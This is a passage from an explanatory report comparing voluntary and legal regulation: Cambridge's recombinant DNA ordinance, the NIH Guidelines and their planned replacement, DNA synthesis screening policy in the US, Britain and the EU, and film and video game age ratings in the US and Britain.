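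The council adopted most of their recommendations by nine votes to none on 7 February 1977, and even Vellucci voted in favour. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) applied to every recombinant DNA experiment in the city, whoever paid for it. Anyone who broke the ordinance faced a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close the laboratory.

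The additions to the NIH text required an EK2 host or better for all work at P3 and banned experiments that needed more containment than that combination. Laboratories had to test their new organisms for resistance to common antibiotics and try to monitor whether bacteria had colonised their workers' intestines. A city biohazards committee reviewed proposals and visited laboratories, and each institution's own committee had to include a community representative approved by the city.

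Cambridge adopted the Guidelines together with any future amendments, so the city council did not have to vote again each time NIH changed them. But if NIH lowered the containment required for an experiment, the city's committee had to approve the change before local laboratories could use the lower level.

In 1981 the council extended the ordinance to large-scale commercial research and manufacturing. The Harvard Crimson reported that the council voted eight to one, with Vellucci opposed. Biogen, a biotechnology company, was planning to move to the city and had said it would be happy to follow the NIH Guidelines. The council made companies pay for the staff who would enforce the guidelines. Councillor Saundra Graham asked, "Why should we pay for the profits of private industry?"

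Eight other cities and two states also passed laws, according to Cambridge Day. Fitchburg, also in Massachusetts, has rules similar to Cambridge's. It requires every institution using recombinant DNA to follow the NIH Guidelines, obtain an annual permit and accept an inspection at least once a year, with fines of up to $500 for each day of a violation. One stated purpose of the rules is to promote the biotechnology industry by making its obligations clear.

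Local law did not drive the industry away from Cambridge, where 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits. Sam Lipson, who chairs the Cambridge biosafety committee, says the city's experience of overseeing the work helped attract Biogen. He has an obvious interest in thinking so, and companies also had good reason to want to be near Harvard and MIT. The city's experience shows that a binding local rule need not cripple research, as the universities had feared it would, but not what would have happened if hundreds of towns had each written a different rule.

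### Britain used a law it already had

Britain made part of its system compulsory in 1978 without passing a new act. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 already required employers to protect their workers and the public as far as was reasonably practicable, and it allowed ministers to add detailed regulations. Regulations made in 1978 required anyone planning genetic manipulation to notify both the Health and Safety Executive (the workplace safety regulator) and the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group (GMAG). This requirement applied to companies as well as universities, and failing to notify was an offence.

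The regulations let the government require every laboratory to report its work without fixing containment levels in law. GMAG, whose members included scientists, trade unionists and representatives of the public, advised on individual experiments and could change its advice as the evidence changed. If a laboratory ignored that advice and put people at risk, inspectors could still act under the general duty in the 1974 Act. Fredrickson contrasts the long American code with the British preference for minimum rules that developed case by case, like the common law.

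American officials considered a similar shortcut. Section 361 of the Public Health Service Act lets the government make regulations to stop the spread of communicable disease. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, suggested using it in 1976, and Senators Kennedy and Adlai Stevenson asked Califano to do so in May 1978. His department refused, saying its lawyers thought he might exceed his authority. Zimmerman had reported that the route would work legally, but that many people thought it would set a bad precedent for regulating other activities. Recombinant DNA had not given anyone a disease, so a court might well have sided with the department's lawyers. The British act was a better fit because it covered risks at work in general, and British ministers did not have to settle a dispute about the powers of individual states.

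### Were flexible guidelines better than a statute?

LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served three terms on NIH's advisory committee, thinks the American arrangement worked well. In his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, he estimates that the restrictions set research back by two or three years at most. Most of the research was federally funded, so few scientists could ignore the rules. The committee met in public and published its records. It relaxed the Guidelines quickly once the fears had faded, and by about 1982 it had passed most of the remaining oversight to local institutions. A statute that fixed the 1976 containment levels would have kept harmless experiments in expensive laboratories for much longer.

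But the Guidelines were not very flexible at first. NIH had set out no procedure for revising them, and Fredrickson concedes that they were practically frozen for two and a half years. The 1979 revision took two rounds of public hearings, an environmental assessment and a review of 170 letters. Zimmerman's interim bill might have been more flexible in 1978, because it would have let the Secretary exempt a safe experiment by signing an order. Kennedy's licensing commission would almost certainly have been less flexible than the Guidelines.

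The absence of a disaster does not show that the Guidelines were adequate. Recombinant DNA turned out to pose no unusual danger, so laboratories would probably have been safe even under much weaker rules. Fredrickson warns against judging Asilomar by what people learned later.

Critics objected to who made the decisions. On the third day of Asilomar, members of Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, circulated a letter saying that molecular biologists could not regulate the field wisely alone. They wanted the pause to continue until the public had a say. The conference never formally discussed the letter. As the controversy spread to towns and Congress, Science for the People's *Dealing With Experts* argued that scientists should no longer regulate the research through NIH, which paid for most of their work.

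The critics also think the scientists asked too narrow a question. The Guidelines dealt with accidents. A panel of molecular biologists was well qualified to discuss how a bacterium might escape, but less qualified to decide who should profit from the technique or how to prevent its deliberate misuse. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who worked on recombinant DNA at the time, says the debate ignored bioterrorism. Susan Wright's *Molecular Politics*, a critical history, describes biomedical research as an "affected industry" and the failure of the federal bills as "derailing legislation".

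NIH addressed part of this criticism. It held public hearings starting in 1976, and in 1978 Califano brought more non-scientists onto its advisory committee. Walters, who otherwise admires Asilomar, agrees that the invitation list was narrow and sees a theoretical case for separating the body that oversees research from the one that funds it.

The Cambridge review board is the best evidence that the scientists could have involved the public sooner. Its members had no experience of biological research and took about four months to reach conclusions close to NIH's. But they had NIH's detailed published rules to judge. A similar group at Asilomar would have had a much harder job, because the experts were still arguing about what the risks were.

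### The Guidelines in 2026

The Guidelines are still in force and a condition of NIH funding. If an institution takes any NIH money for recombinant DNA research, the Guidelines cover all of its work in that field, including projects with other funding. NIH last revised them in April 2024, adding requirements for gene drives, which are genetic changes designed to spread through a population. The revision took effect that September, according to the University of Maine's *Biosafety NIH Revisions* (2024).

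NIH now plans to replace the guidelines. NIH (2025) announced a review of its biosafety rules on 9 September 2025 and published a draft policy on 19 August 2026. The draft covers natural germs that cause human disease, as well as toxins and prions, even if nobody has altered any DNA. A boundary based on hazard is more sensible than one based on the method a scientist uses, because a dangerous natural virus can be a greater hazard than a harmless bacterium with one added gene.

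The draft is stricter than the current rules in some ways and looser in others, according to a comparison published by NIH (2026). Institutions would have to post all their incident reports on a public website, whereas people now have to file a Freedom of Information Act request to see the reports NIH holds. Institutions would no longer report minor incidents to NIH. One member of a local biosafety committee could approve some low-risk experiments on the committee's behalf, which the current rules forbid. The policy would no longer cover genetically modified plants.

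NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes a policy that would cover all biohazard research at any institution that receives NIH funding. Institutions without that funding, including private companies, would still not be covered, and NIH asked how it could encourage them to comply voluntarily. The comment period closed on 19 October 2026, and the policy would take effect six months after NIH publishes the final version.

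The change could complicate local laws that rely on the Guidelines. The City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Technology* (1993), a later version of its ordinance, provides that if NIH abolishes the Guidelines, the last edition stays in force in the city. Fitchburg keeps the old edition only if NIH rescinds it without issuing new guidelines. If Cambridge still uses the 1993 wording, its lawyers may have to decide whether NIH has amended the Guidelines or abolished them. The city could still hold a company that works on genetically modified plants to federal rules that NIH has dropped.

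## DNA synthesis: screening customers and orders

When NIH issued its Guidelines in 1976, a scientist who wanted a gene usually had to cut it out of an organism. Now a laboratory can send the sequence to a company, which builds the DNA from chemicals and mails it. For more than 20 years, some of these companies have checked what customers order and who they are, although no American law required it. On 5 November 2026, the White House made such checks a condition of federal research funding. The rule does not cover buyers who use only private money.

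### Why the companies began to check

Researchers use synthetic DNA to develop vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests. Synthesis companies sell it in pieces ranging from short strands to whole genes. Other firms sell benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in the customer's laboratory.

In 2002 scientists at Stony Brook, in New York, reported that they had made infectious poliovirus from synthetic DNA, without starting from a live virus. One of them, Eckard Wimmer, called the work a warning about terrorism. The industry was already worried. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Blue Heron Biotech, an early synthesis company, agreed to test software that compared orders with the genomes of dangerous pathogens, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026).

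Companies soon had a legal reason to be careful too. In December 2004 Congress made it a crime to synthesise smallpox virus without authorisation, with a minimum sentence of 25 years. The law's broad definition of the virus arguably covered the related virus used in smallpox vaccine, and manufacturers feared they might unwittingly help someone commit a serious crime by filling an order. In June 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* had a small fragment of smallpox DNA, chosen to minimise the hazard, delivered to a house in London.

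Seven companies formed a consortium that summer. They wanted to prevent misuse and to lobby for clear regulation before a disaster led Congress to pass something worse. They cited the smallpox law as an example of what to avoid. The consortium relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

### The protocol of 2009

The companies then disagreed about how much checking was enough. An association founded by five German firms drafted a code under which software would compare each order with a public database of DNA sequences and a human expert would identify the closest match. Experts are expensive, and the price of DNA was falling. In mid-2009 GeneArt and DNA2.0, two of the largest manufacturers, proposed to drop the expert and have software check orders against a list of worrying sequences.

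Two companies proposed a screening standard that was faster and cheaper but less thorough, and the journal *Nature* described the dispute as a "standards war". Critics objected that many firms already screened more effectively, and the two companies withdrew their proposal by September.

The German group finished its code on 3 November 2009. On 19 November GeneArt, DNA2.0 and three other companies announced the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose protocol also required expert review. Companies following the protocol compare each order with a database of regulated pathogens and with public collections of known sequences. If the software finds a worrying match, an expert decides whether to accept the order, refuse it or look further into the customer.

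The company also checks customers' names against government lists. Anyone who orders DNA from a regulated pathogen must explain what it is for, and the company independently verifies them. Vaccine developers also order this DNA, so an order for it does not mean that the buyer is dangerous. Members keep their screening records for eight years.

### From advice to a condition of funding

In December 2006, a federal advisory board had already recommended that the government require common screening standards and tie research funding to the use of companies that met them. Officials chose voluntary guidance instead, because they could update it easily and would not need a new regulatory system. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published a draft eight days after the IGSC's announcement and the final version in October 2010. Some people in the industry complained that the guidance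 set a lower standard than the one they already followed.

The J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics research centre, reported in 2015 that companies widely complied with the guidance. It still favoured a condition on federal funding, reasoning that federally funded scientists bought so much of the DNA sold in the United States that few suppliers could afford to lose them as customers.

HHS did not revise the guidance until October 2023. The new version was still voluntary, but it extended to RNA and advised customers and makers of benchtop synthesizers as well as synthesis companies. It also asked companies to look for harmful sequences from organisms that no law regulated.

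In the same month, President Biden signed an executive order on artificial intelligence that directed the White House science office to write a screening framework and funding agencies to enforce it through their grants. Under the resulting 2024 framework, funded researchers would have to buy from suppliers that declared they met its standards. The order also directed two agencies to develop ways of testing those declarations, but neither had done so when President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. The rescission left the framework's standing in doubt.

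The framework's first stage was due to take effect on 26 April 2025, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. On 5 May Trump signed an order of his own, which gave the science office 90 days to revise or replace the framework. He wanted stronger enforcement and a way to cover research that receives no federal funding. The science office missed the deadline by 15 months.

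### What the 2026 policy requires

The new National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening replaces the 2024 framework and will take effect in stages, applying in full from October 2027. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will then have to buy synthetic DNA, synthetic RNA and benchtop synthesizers from an approved supplier. HHS will publish the list of approved suppliers, according to *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, CITI Program's guide for research institutions.

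The main change from 2024 is that suppliers no longer vouch for themselves and must send orders to a screening service that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, has tested. They must also verify customers, report flagged orders to the authorities and keep records for at least eight years, as in the IGSC protocol. A benchtop machine must refuse any job that a verified screening service has not authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked.

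The penalties are heavier than those NIH could impose in the 1970s. A researcher who breaks the policy can lose funding immediately and be barred from federal grants for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against a whole university. The policy also invokes the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. These details come from *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats and has long campaigned for screening.

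Trump's order was meant to cover privately funded research, but the policy does not. It only encourages screening for all orders. A president generally needs a statute to impose new duties on private buyers. *A risk-based framework* estimates that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding.

Biosecurity experts welcomed the policy with reservations, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford saw the move from voluntary to verified screening as real progress but doubted that NIST would get the money to do its part in time. Kevin Esvelt of MIT expected much more work for universities' biosafety officers. NIST's duties under the policy depend on available funding, so a tight budget could delay the testing that the scheme relies on.

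### Why a company might ask for a law

Companies that already screen have a commercial reason to want all their competitors to screen too. Suppose two companies each spend $80 to make the same piece of DNA, and screening costs an average of $10 an order. The first screens and charges $95, for a profit of $5, while the second doesn't screen and charges $88.

| | Company that screens | Holdout | Holdout under a law |
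|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of making the DNA | $80 | $80 | $80 |
| Cost of screening | $10 | $0 | $10 |
| Profit or loss at a price of $88 | −$2 | $8 | −$2 |

A customer who cares only about price will choose the holdout. If the first company matches the $88 price, it loses $2 on every order. If it stops screening, it can compete again, but then neither company screens. A law that covers both companies raises the holdout's costs to $90, so it can't keep charging $88 without losing money. If the holdout raises its price to $95, the first company no longer loses business by screening, and the holdout's old customers pay $7 more per order.

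Cheaper DNA makes the problem worse. If the cost of making the order falls from $80 to $30 and screening still costs $10, screening rises from a ninth of the total cost to a quarter. Epstein and colleagues report that companies and other commenters described this trend to HHS when it consulted on its guidance in 2020. Screening's share had grown because the machines had become cheaper while the cost of having experts investigate flagged orders had not fallen.

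A funding condition solves only part of the problem. Suppose 75 of every 100 customers have federal grants. The supplier that doesn't screen must start screening to sell to them, but it can forgo their business and keep undercutting its rival for the other 25. A supplier that serves both groups could even screen only the funded customers, since, as NTI points out, nothing requires it to screen everyone. The White House accepts the basic argument, stating in the policy's preamble that responsible firms have had to compete with firms that skip safeguards, but it does not measure lost sales.

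Large companies also have a less admirable reason to support a law, because screening costs them less per order than it costs small competitors. If the software and staff for screening cost $200,000 a year, that is $2 an order for a company with 100,000 orders and $40 for one with 5,000. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Mehta and Hopkins (2026) support a mandate but warn that it could entrench the biggest suppliers. They want more independent screening services, so that small firms can buy the checks instead of building their own systems. Two nonprofit projects, SecureDNA and IBBIS, already offer free software, which reduces small firms' costs, but the firms still have to pay an expert to follow up matches.

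### The bills in Congress

The leading American proposal for a market-wide rule is the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741). Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced it on 29 January 2026, and it went to the Senate commerce committee. The bill would require the Secretary of Commerce to write binding regulations. According to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, these would cover every company that sells synthetic DNA to American customers and include audits and tests with simulated suspicious orders.

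The House has its own bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197. Neither bill had become law by mid-November 2026, and both will lapse if they do not pass before the current Congress ends. NTI wants the sponsors to merge them and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. A narrower House bill from April 2025 would have NIST develop technical standards for screening.

States have done little to fill the gap. A 2022 California law requires the state university system to write purchasing guidance that favours suppliers with safeguards, and asks the separate University of California to do the same. Legislators in California and New York have since introduced bills aimed at the suppliers themselves.

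### Britain and the European Union

Britain published screening guidance in October 2024. It resembles the American guidance of 2023 and asks companies to verify every customer and to have regular customers update their details every 18 months. The guidance is voluntary, and Britain has no counterpart to the American funding condition.

The European Commission went further on 16 December 2025, when it proposed a Biotech Act that would require every business selling synthetic DNA or RNA in the European Union to screen orders, regardless of who paid for them. National authorities would audit companies according to risk, and companies that broke the rules could face fines of up to 5% of their annual worldwide revenue. The proposal has no legal force until the European Parliament and the member states' governments agree on a text. In their October 2026 survey, Mehta and Hopkins list it as under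 consideration and expect adoption in 2027.

American or European rules could affect suppliers elsewhere, because a foreign company has to meet them to sell in those markets. A company that never sells to Americans or Europeans would not have this incentive. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American customers buy 30–40% of the world's synthetic DNA. China has no national screening policy, but BGI and Tsingke, two of its main suppliers, have joined the IGSC and declare that they screen.

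### Who wants a mandate, and who objects

Support for an American screening law is unusually broad. Nobel laureates, former national security officials, leaders of American synthesis companies and the heads of four AI developers signed a June 2026 open letter calling for mandatory screening, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) by FAI, a think tank that helped organise the letter. Twist and Ginkgo, two American biotechnology companies, have endorsed legislation. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026), which supports S. 3741, argued that many leading American firms already meet the standards the bill would set.

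The supporters mostly give security reasons, but some want a statute because it is harder to reverse. ARI, an advocacy group, warns in *Report Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) that companies may not invest in screening if each new administration changes the policy. For example, a supplier that prepared for the 2024 framework's April 2025 start date then waited a year and a half to learn what would replace it.

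Open opposition has been rarer and has often been about who should regulate. In 2021 a Maryland bill would have fined uncertified suppliers up to $1,000 a day. The Maryland Tech Council, a trade association, opposed it partly because companies might face different rules in every state, and said the matter needed federal regulation. The sponsors withdrew the bill before a vote. The council's objection does not apply to a federal law. The universities made a similar objection to local rules on recombinant DNA in the 1970s.

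Other critics doubt how much screening achieves. Some scientists argued in response to the 2010 guidance that making a pathogen takes practical skill that people can't buy online. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins, said then that the government should resist calls for stricter oversight, because a database of dangerous sequences would be costly and slow to update. By 2021 she was testifying for the Maryland bill. She still regards screening as only one of many measures, and wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help in a natural pandemic.

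A screening mandate also raises a secrecy problem that electrical codes do not. Several commenters on the 2023 guidance warned that a complete public list of dangerous sequences could help someone do harm. But if regulators keep part of the list confidential, a company may have trouble challenging an entry, and outsiders can't easily judge whether the list is too long or too short.

The list will also need frequent revision. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) set out the plans of Sentinel Bio, a funder that hopes to have more than 80% of suppliers screening both orders and customers by 2030. They call the November policy a big step, but accept that advances in AI and biology could make screening less reliable than they had hoped, and say they would move their funding elsewhere in that case. Congress would find it harder to change course,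 so ARI wants any statute to include a process for updating the technical rules without new legislation.

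## Film and game ratings: the United States and Britain compared

Many DNA suppliers want Congress to make every competitor screen orders as they do, but American film studios and game publishers have usually wanted legislators not to intervene. Since the 1930s they have restricted or rated their own products, largely to prevent official censorship, and courts have repeatedly blocked attempts to turn the ratings into law. British film companies set up a ratings board for similar reasons, but a British shop that ignores the age rating on a disc now commits a crime.

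### Why Hollywood regulated itself

In 1915 the US Supreme Court ruled that showing films was simply a business and that the constitutional protection of free speech did not cover it. States and cities could therefore censor films, and many did. The studios formed a trade association in 1922, and in 1930 it adopted the Production Code, a list of things films should not show, such as adultery presented as attractive or justified.

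Studios often ignored the Code until 1934, when Catholic bishops organised a boycott and some members of Congress were calling for federal regulation. The association then forbade its members to release a film without its seal of approval and set a $25,000 fine for doing so. The largest studios also owned many of the best cinemas, so a film without a seal could be shown in few places.

The Code later lost both of its supports. From 1948, antitrust rulings forced the studios to sell their cinemas. In 1952 the Supreme Court held that New York could not ban an Italian film, *The Miracle*, for being sacrilegious. Macmillan's *The First Amendment beyond the Printed Page* explains that this ruling gave films the same constitutional footing as books and newspapers. Studios now had less reason to fear government censors. In 1953 United Artists released a comedy, *The Moon Is Blue*, without a seal,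 and it made money.

Two Supreme Court decisions in April 1968 revived the threat of government regulation. One upheld a New York law against selling minors sexual magazines, including those that adults could lawfully buy. The other struck down a Dallas ordinance that let a city board declare films "not suitable for young persons". According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Interstate Circuit Inc v Dallas*, the board could do this if it thought a film was likely to encourage crime, delinquency or sexual promiscuity. The Court ruled eight to one that this standard was too vague, so a more precisely worded ordinance might survive.

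The studios' association, by then called the Motion Picture Association of America (MPAA), replaced the Code with age ratings that November. By 1970 there were four: G for all ages, GP for parental guidance, R for films that under-17s could see only with a parent or guardian, and X for films they could not see at all. No law required anyone to submit a film or to turn a child away.

The private rating system could change without a vote in any legislature. In 1984 the Motion Picture Association of America added PG-13 after the director Steven Spielberg suggested a category between PG and R. The ratings also affected what adults could see. Renold's *The Contemporary Movie Rating System in America* describes how the ratings board had the violent climax of Sam Peckinpah's *Straw Dogs* cut just before the film's release. If a city had ordered the cuts, Peckinpah could have challenged them under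 the First Amendment, but the amendment protects free speech only against the government and gave him no claim against a trade association.

Video games followed the same course more quickly. In December 1993 Senators Joseph Lieberman and Herb Kohl held hearings on violent games such as *Mortal Kombat*, in which players could tear out a defeated opponent's heart. A bill introduced two months later would have created a federal ratings commission unless the industry produced a credible system of its own. Publishers set up the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB) in 1994, and the bill did not advance. The ESRB's ratings include M, for players aged 17 and over, and AO, for adults only.

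### Laws that borrowed the ratings

Some legislators tried to attach penalties to the film ratings. Pennsylvania set a fine of up to $1,000 for exhibitors who used an MPAA rating to advertise a film as suitable for families and then showed it with a trailer that was unsuitable by the MPAA's standards. Repeat offenders could go to prison for two years.

A federal court struck down the Pennsylvania law in *Motion Picture Association of America, Inc. v. Specter* (1970). The evidence showed that the MPAA had no defined standards; twelve people, four in New York and eight on the Pacific coast, watched films and graded them according to their own reactions. The statute did not define "suitable for family or children's viewing" either, and the phrase matched none of the four ratings. A cinema that showed only unrated films could not break the law, the judges noted, so Pennsylvania had in effect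 threatened to punish cinemas for taking part in a voluntary scheme.

Kenosha, Wisconsin, went further with an ordinance that barred anyone under 18 from an R or X film without a parent, guardian or spouse. On 1 July 1970 a married couple took their children and three of the children's friends to see *Woodstock*, which had an R rating. The cinema refused to admit the young people because they had no birth certificates to show who their parents were.

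The family sued, and in *Engdahl v. City of Kenosha, Wisconsin* (1970) a federal judge barred the city from enforcing the ordinance while the case continued. The city admitted that it did not know what standards, if any, the MPAA used. The city had written its own detailed standards, but they applied only when a citizen petitioned a local appeals board to change a film's rating. The judge thought this wrongly placed the burden on citizens, because a censor must prove that a film lacks constitutional protection before restricting it.

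These ratings differed from the private texts that governments adopt successfully. A city council can read the National Electrical Code before making it law, but it can't read the ratings of films that haven't been made yet. Each rating is a new judgement about a particular work, so a government that enforces ratings by law must either trust the private board in advance or have an official check every decision.

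Minnesota tried again with games in 2006. Its law was unusual because it punished the child. Anyone under 17 who knowingly bought or rented a game rated M or AO could receive a civil penalty of up to $25. Shops had to display a sign about the rule in 30-point type.

Three trained reviewers, selected at random, proposed each ESRB rating, and focus groups of consumers evaluated it. The state could argue that this was more methodical than the work of the film raters of 1970. But in *Entertainment Software Ass'n v. Hatch* (2006), a federal district judge found no evidence showing what the reviewers' training covered or whether different panels would give a game the same rating. The ESRB also had "no duty to answer to the public". Publishers could challenge a rating, but parents and the state could not.

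Minnesota argued that Kenosha's only mistake was relying on a board without clear standards, which would mean a state could fix the problem by having the ESRB publish clearer ones. The judge disagreed and read the Kenosha decision as rejecting the delegation itself, much as the private nondelegation doctrine does. He also struck down the law on the separate ground that it violated free speech.

In *Entertainment Software Ass'n v. Swanson* (2008), the Eighth Circuit upheld the ruling solely because Minnesota had not proved that violent games harm children, and it expressly left the other questions open, including the disagreement about delegation. The judges were plainly uncomfortable with this result. They described M-rated games in which players decapitate victims with chainsaws or suffocate them with plastic bags, and thought the evidence substantially supported the state's fears. But precedent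 required near-certain proof of causation, which the court said might reflect "a refined estrangement from reality".

### California writes its own definition

The delegation objection is about who makes the decision, so a legislature can avoid it by writing the criteria itself. The free-speech objection still applies to such a law, as it did in California.

California's 2005 law set its own definition of a violent game and did not mention the ESRB's ratings. It covered games in which the player could kill, maim, dismember or sexually assault an image of a human being, if the game also met further tests, such as appealing to a deviant or morbid interest of minors. A shop that sold or rented such a game to anyone under 18 faced a fine of up to $1,000, but parents could still buy it for their children.

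The Supreme Court struck the law down in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) by seven votes to two. Justice Scalia, writing for five of the seven, held that games communicate ideas and have the same protection as books and films. States may restrict children's access to sexual material, but he found no American tradition of restricting their access to violence, and noted how much of it *Grimm's Fairy Tales* contain. California therefore had to show that its law served a compelling need and was closely tailored to meet it. The studies it cited found at most a correlation between violent games and small effects on children's behaviour, and one of its experts had reported similar effects from cartoons.

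The industry's ratings helped to defeat the law. The Ninth Circuit named the ESRB system as a less restrictive way for the state to pursue its aims, according to a summary by the Entertainment Software Association (2024), the publishers' trade body. Scalia later noted that shops already refused most children who tried to buy M-rated games, and he did not think that filling the remaining gap could be a compelling state interest.

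Justice Breyer, dissenting, thought a modest restriction was justified because one child in five could still buy such games. Justice Thomas also dissented, arguing that free speech, as the founders understood it, gave nobody a right to address children without going through their parents. Two other justices, Alito and Roberts, agreed that the law should be struck down but thought the problem was its vague definition, and they would have left room for a better-drafted law. The majority's reasoning leaves much less room for one, and it gives publishers a legal incentive to keep their voluntary system working.

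### Whether shops followed the ratings

The FTC tested shops by sending children aged 13 to 16 to buy M-rated games without a parent. In 2000, 85% succeeded. The share fell to 78% in 2001, 69% in 2003 and 42% in 2005. The agency ran the same test on cinema tickets for R-rated films, DVDs of those films, and CDs with a warning label for explicit lyrics. The table shows the percentage of children who managed to buy each product in later surveys.

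| Survey | M-rated games | Tickets to R-rated films | R-rated DVDs | CDs with a warning label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 20% | 28% | 54% | 72% |
| Winter 2010–11 | 13% | 33% | 38% | 64% |
| Spring 2012 | 13% | 24% | 30% | 47% |

The failure rate fell from 85% to 13% without an enforceable national law, which is impressive. But much still depends on whether a shop makes the effort to enforce a rating. The FTC reported that in its 2012 survey, Target refused to sell an M-rated game to any of the 37 children who tried, but sold R-rated DVDs to 51% of its young shoppers. The company treated one private rating as a firm rule and the other almost as advice, though it presumably sold both products with many of the same tills and staff.

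Smaller sellers were less likely to enforce the ratings. In 2005, children managed to buy M-rated games from 35% of national sellers and 63% of regional and local ones. A trade association has more influence over a chain with a reputation to protect than over an independent shop.

The surveys can't show that ratings work without government pressure, because much of the improvement came while legislators were threatening to act. In 2006, state and federal lawmakers were promoting bans on sales to minors because they thought shops enforced the ratings poorly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Survey*. The FTC was also naming individual chains in its published results. However, the rate stayed at 13% in 2012, a year after *Brown* had removed most of the legal threat. The surveys covered physical shops, so they provide little evidence about teenagers who download games at home.

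### How a fire law let British councils rate films

Early film stock was made of cellulose nitrate, which burns fiercely. Parliament therefore passed the Cinematograph Act 1909, which required most cinemas to obtain a licence from the local council. The Act let councils attach conditions to the licence and did not limit those conditions to fire safety. In 1911 a court upheld a condition in a London licence that required a cinema to close on Sundays, and councils began to use their licences to control the films as well as the buildings.

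Film companies now faced hundreds of potential censors. In 1912 they set up the British Board of Film Censors (BBFC), which charged a fee to examine each film and gave it a certificate. The companies hoped councils would accept one national decision. In 1916 the government considered replacing the board with an official censor but dropped the plan.

Councils could adopt the board's certificates only if they kept the final decision. Middlesex licensed cinemas on the condition that they showed no film the board had not passed. In *Ellis v Dubowski* (1921), the High Court held that condition invalid because the council had handed its power to a private body. Other councils then changed their conditions to let cinemas show a film without the required certificate if the council consented. The High Court accepted a condition of this kind in *Mills v London County Council* (1925).

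Councils rarely overruled the board, but their power to do so gave a film's distributor, or an angry resident, an elected body to complain to. Some councils banned *Monty Python's Life of Brian* in 1979, although the board had passed it. In 2002 several councils let younger children see *Spider-Man*, which the board had restricted to those aged 12 and over. Soon afterwards the board introduced a national 12A certificate, which admits younger children with an adult.

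The British judges asked who held the final power. Kenosha had provided a local appeals board, which resembled the council's right to overrule the BBFC, but its ordinance still failed in court. An American court also had to consider whether the city could restrict the film at all and whether the censor had met the burden of proof. Britain had no equivalent of the First Amendment that would let a judge strike down an act of Parliament.

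Parliament later required councils to control children's admission. Under the Licensing Act 2003, a cinema's licence must require it to follow age restrictions recommended by the BBFC or the council. The council can still replace the BBFC's rating with its own.

### The Video Recordings Act

Cinema licensing did not cover home video, so shops could rent out tapes without a council's permission. In the early 1980s newspapers campaigned against "video nasties", gory films such as *The Driller Killer* that children could rent from corner shops. Parliament responded with the Video Recordings Act 1984, which made it an offence to supply most videos without a classification, or to supply a classified video to someone below the age on its label. The Act exempted music, sport and educational videos, as well as most video games.

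The Home Secretary designated the BBFC's senior officers to classify videos, and the board changed the last word of its name from "Censors" to "Classification". It remained a private body funded by fees from the companies whose work it judged. It had more power over video than over cinema, because councils could not overrule its decisions on video. If it refused a certificate, nobody could legally sell the video anywhere in the country.

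A distributor could appeal to a separate committee, but the Act gave parents no similar right. The Minnesota judge had objected to the same imbalance in the ESRB's procedure. Ministers could, however, withdraw the British board's designation, so an elected official was ultimately responsible for the arrangement.

The board used its power in ways that an American court would not have allowed. In 1989 it refused to classify *Visions of Ecstasy*, a short film about St Teresa of Ávila, because it thought a jury might find the film blasphemous. The European Court of Human Rights upheld the refusal in *Wingrove v United Kingdom* (1996). The distributor of *The Miracle* had won a case against New York on much the same issue 44 years earlier.

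The two countries also required different evidence of harm. Minnesota lost because it could not prove that games caused harm, whereas the British board only had to judge that harm was possible. In 2007 the BBFC refused to classify *Manhunt 2*, the sequel to one of the games that had troubled the Eighth Circuit. The appeals committee narrowly overruled the board, but the High Court sent the case back because the committee had set too high a standard of proof. The Act required the board to consider harm that a work *may* cause. The committee reached the same result, and the game went on sale in 2008 with an 18 certificate.

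### The law that nobody could enforce

In August 2009 the British government announced that the Video Recordings Act had never been enforceable. European rules required member states to notify the European Commission of draft technical regulations so that other countries could object to trade barriers. British officials had not done this for the Act in the 1980s, and the European Court of Justice had since ruled that national courts must not apply regulations that governments had not notified to the Commission. Officials noticed the mistake while preparing to update the system for games.

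Prosecutors dropped pending cases. The video industry's trade body told its members to keep using the classifications, and the large retailers had little reason to stop. The main beneficiaries were sellers who had already been ignoring the system, such as market traders with unclassified pornography. Parliament repealed and immediately revived the Act's provisions through the Video Recordings Act 2010, which took effect that January. The Court of Appeal later refused to reopen old convictions.

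For 25 years, shops had obeyed an Act that courts should not have enforced. This is some evidence of how much a law can achieve merely because people believe in it, but it does not show that the Act was unnecessary. The shops had believed they could be prosecuted, and the five months in which they knew otherwise were too short to show whether the voluntary system would last.

The planned update for games took effect on 30 July 2012. European publishers had created an age-rating system called PEGI (Pan European Game Information) in 2003, and publishers already put its labels on many British games voluntarily. Under the new rules, another designated body, the Video Standards Council, applies PEGI's criteria to games sold in Britain. A shop that sells a disc rated 12, 16 or 18 to anyone under that age commits an offence. Britain gave legal force to private game ratings four years after an American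 appeals court upheld the injunction against Minnesota's similar law.

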